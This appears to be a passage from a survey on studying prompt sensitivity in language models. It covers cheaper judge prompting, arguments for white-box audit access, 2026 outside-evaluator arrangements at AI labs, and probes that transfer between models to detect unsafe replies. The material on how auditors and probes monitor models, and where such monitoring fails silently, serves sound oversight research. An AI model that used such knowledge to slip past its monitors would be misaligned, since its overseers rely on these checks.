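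The researchers measured the average error in predicting the chance that all runs succeed and the chance that at least one does, across every number of runs up to 60. The mixture reduced this error from 13.65 to 1.42 points on 3,600 graduate-level questions, and from 12.90 to 4.84 points on a collection of tests with only 30 mathematics problems each. Direct counting was more accurate once the researchers had at least as many runs as the prediction covered.

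Studies that use model judges can save calls by rewording the judge's instructions only where this is likely to change the verdict. Subasic and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a judge's first verdict will differ from the most common verdict across five prompts. It flags 85 percent of the verdicts that differ and wrongly flags 31 percent of those that do not. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 first verdicts differ. The classifier would flag about 470 verdicts, including 255 of the 300. Running the other four prompts only on the flagged verdicts would bring the total to about 2,900 calls instead of 5,000 but would leave about 45 verdicts uncorrected. On tasks with only two possible verdicts, the first verdict matched the most common one in 94.7 percent of cases, so extra prompts would change little.

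### The argument for deeper access

Anyone who can pay for the calls can use black-box methods. Grey-box methods work only with the minority of services that return token probabilities, and white-box methods require either open weights or the developer's cooperation.

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that audits need more than black-box access. A limited number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Auditors also can't tell from queries alone whether a behavior comes from the model or from filters around it, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, retrain the model to look for hidden abilities, and trace errors to particular components. Casper and colleagues also argued that auditors should see training data,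 documentation and the developer's own test results.

One of their examples is close to prompt sensitivity. An auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to users who say they are conservative or liberal. With text alone, the auditor can only look for cases of tailoring. If a classifier could not tell the two groups apart from the model's hidden states, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike.

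In practice, this test would rarely give such a clear result. A model that understands the sentence "I am a conservative" will almost certainly represent its meaning, whether or not that representation affects the model's answers. The auditor would then have to alter the representation and see whether the answers change, using the controls that such experiments need. Internal access therefore gives auditors better tools for explaining a failure, but it cannot yet guarantee that a large model has no failures. Casper and colleagues describe scaling up thorough internal analysis as an open challenge.

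The main objection is security. An auditor could leak the weights, which would harm the developer and could help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

- An interface could run the auditor's analysis on the developer's servers without letting the auditor copy the weights. The auditor might first develop the analysis on a mock version of the model.
- Auditors could work in secure rooms at the company, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.
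- Contracts and laws could punish leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

Casper and colleagues warn that even when an interface withholds the weights, someone could reconstruct them from some intermediate values, such as the products of weights and activations. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate.

Casper and colleagues cited OpenAI's fine-tuning service as an example of an interface that lets outsiders run a process on a closed model's weights. OpenAI has since closed the service to new users and is winding it down.

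### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Such arrangements are voluntary. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says these evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models.

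Anthropic announced the first detailed arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly.

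Other evaluators have less access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a three-tier scheme in which only METR has reached the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

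Neither CNA nor Infobae reports whether METR may read activations. If Anthropic's risk teams have tools for this, equal access might include them. But the ban on architectural details suggests otherwise, because raw activations reveal how many layers a model has and how wide they are. A tool that returned only a probe's score would keep those details hidden, though METR would have to trust the tool or find a way to check it.

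The same conflict affects publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly because information about risk can overlap with trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. White-box accounts of instability are especially likely to overlap with trade secrets. For example, reporting that one head in layer 16 carries a distractor's influence reveals part of the architecture as well as a fault, whereas a list of prompts and changed answers reveals much less.

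### Why a probe does not carry over

An auditor usually cannot build one ordinary probe and use it on several models. The probe has one weight for each number in a hidden state, so it cannot run on a model with wider or narrower layers. It usually fails on other models of the same width too, because training gives the individual numbers different meanings in each model.

A probe trained on one model can fail on another that stores the same information differently. Suppose one model represents a prompt as (1, 0), and a second model stores the same information rotated by 90 degrees, as (0, 1). A probe that reads the first number gets 1 from the first model and 0 from the second. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) confirmed this problem with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and number of layers.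 When they moved ordinary probes between the two models, the probes performed at chance level.

Attention heads don't correspond by number across models, so head 11 in layer 16 of Qwen has no special relation to head 11 in layer 16 of another model. The head-removal result also did not clearly replicate in other models.

### Relative representations

Bakker and Louizos avoid the problem by describing each prompt through its relation to a fixed set of other prompts, called anchors. For a model with hidden states *h₁*, *h₂* and so on at the chosen position, they join the states from all layers into one long vector *g*. They then measure the angle between the vector for a prompt *x* and the vector for each anchor *a_k*:

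r_k(x) = arccos[g(x) · g(a_k) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_k)‖)]

With 300 anchors, every prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. In the two-dimensional example, an anchor at (1, 1) in the first model would be at (−1, 1) in the second, and the angle between prompt and anchor is 45 degrees in both.

The researchers train a probe on one model's angles and apply it unchanged to another model. The second model must process the anchors once, but no labels from it are needed. The table compares the AUROC of these transferred probes with that of anchored probes trained on the target model. When several source models are available, the method picks the probe that works best on the other sources. The last column shows how much of the AUROC above 0.5 remains after transfer.

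| What the probe predicts | Trained on the target | Transferred | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| The right option, MMLU with two choices | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| The right option, TruthfulQA with two choices | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |

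The mathematics result is the most impressive, because the transferred probe matched an ordinary probe trained on the target, which scored 0.779. The MMLU result may be partly due to an easier task, since a probe that only detects which option a model is about to choose will usually find the right option if the model is accurate. This could also explain why transfer on TruthfulQA was near chance for Llama 3.2 3B, the least accurate model on that test.

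A probe can work on a much larger model than the one it was trained on. When Bakker and Louizos applied a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, it reached 0.948 on MMLU, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. A probe transferred from the larger model to the smaller one performed close to chance. Anchored probes also lost less accuracy than ordinary ones after the model was trained further, which could reduce the need to repeat the set-up.

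But transfer can fail without an obvious warning. On mathematics, the probe scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, although one trained on that model's own data reached about 0.785. The information was present, but the decision rule learned from other models did not capture it. An auditor without labels from the target model could not have told that the transfer had failed.

None of these probes predicts prompt sensitivity, so whether a probe for unstable answers would transfer is untested. The method also needs the target model's activations, so an outside auditor can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help. A developer could compute the angles on its own servers and share only those. The angles wouldn't reveal the number of layers or their width, but they also wouldn't show where to intervene, because the method merges all the layers. Bakker and Louizos cite earlier work that transfers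 interventions between models, but that method has to learn a separate mapping for each pair.

### A staged study

A researcher with a limited budget can use the cheap methods to decide where the expensive ones are worthwhile.

1. **Text across many models.** Run the questions and rewrites on all 20 models, with repeats of every version, and select the cases in which rewording changes answers by more than the noise floor. Confirm them with fresh runs. If no question were truly sensitive, a test at the 5 percent level would still flag about 25 of 500 in each model.
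2. **Probabilities on the selected cases.** Where token probabilities are available, check whether each answer changed because of a near tie or because of a large shift in probability. Include some cases with stable answers, since their probabilities may have shifted too.
3. **Intervention in one open model.** Choose a model that fails on many of the same rewrites as the closed ones. Patch about 100 pairs with matched controls, then test the best edits on questions that played no part in choosing them.

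The last stage can produce predictions that researchers can test on closed models with text alone. Suppose patching shows that an irrelevant quantity causes errors in an open model only when it has the same units as the answer. Researchers can then change the quantity's units in new prompts and check whether closed models' errors disappear too. Casper and colleagues describe a precedent in adversarial attacks, where several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches that used the gradients of open models.

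Ordinary rewordings may transfer less well between models. Maia Polo and colleagues found that no templates were consistently best across their 15 open models. An open model's reaction to a template is therefore weak evidence of how a closed model will react, so researchers have to test each prediction on each closed model.

A successful prediction would show only that the closed model responds to the same feature of the prompt. The closed model might use different heads or layers, and a hidden instruction or filter added by the provider could also contribute. Removing a head from the open model cannot show which of these factors contribute to the closed model's response, or whether the same repair would work there.
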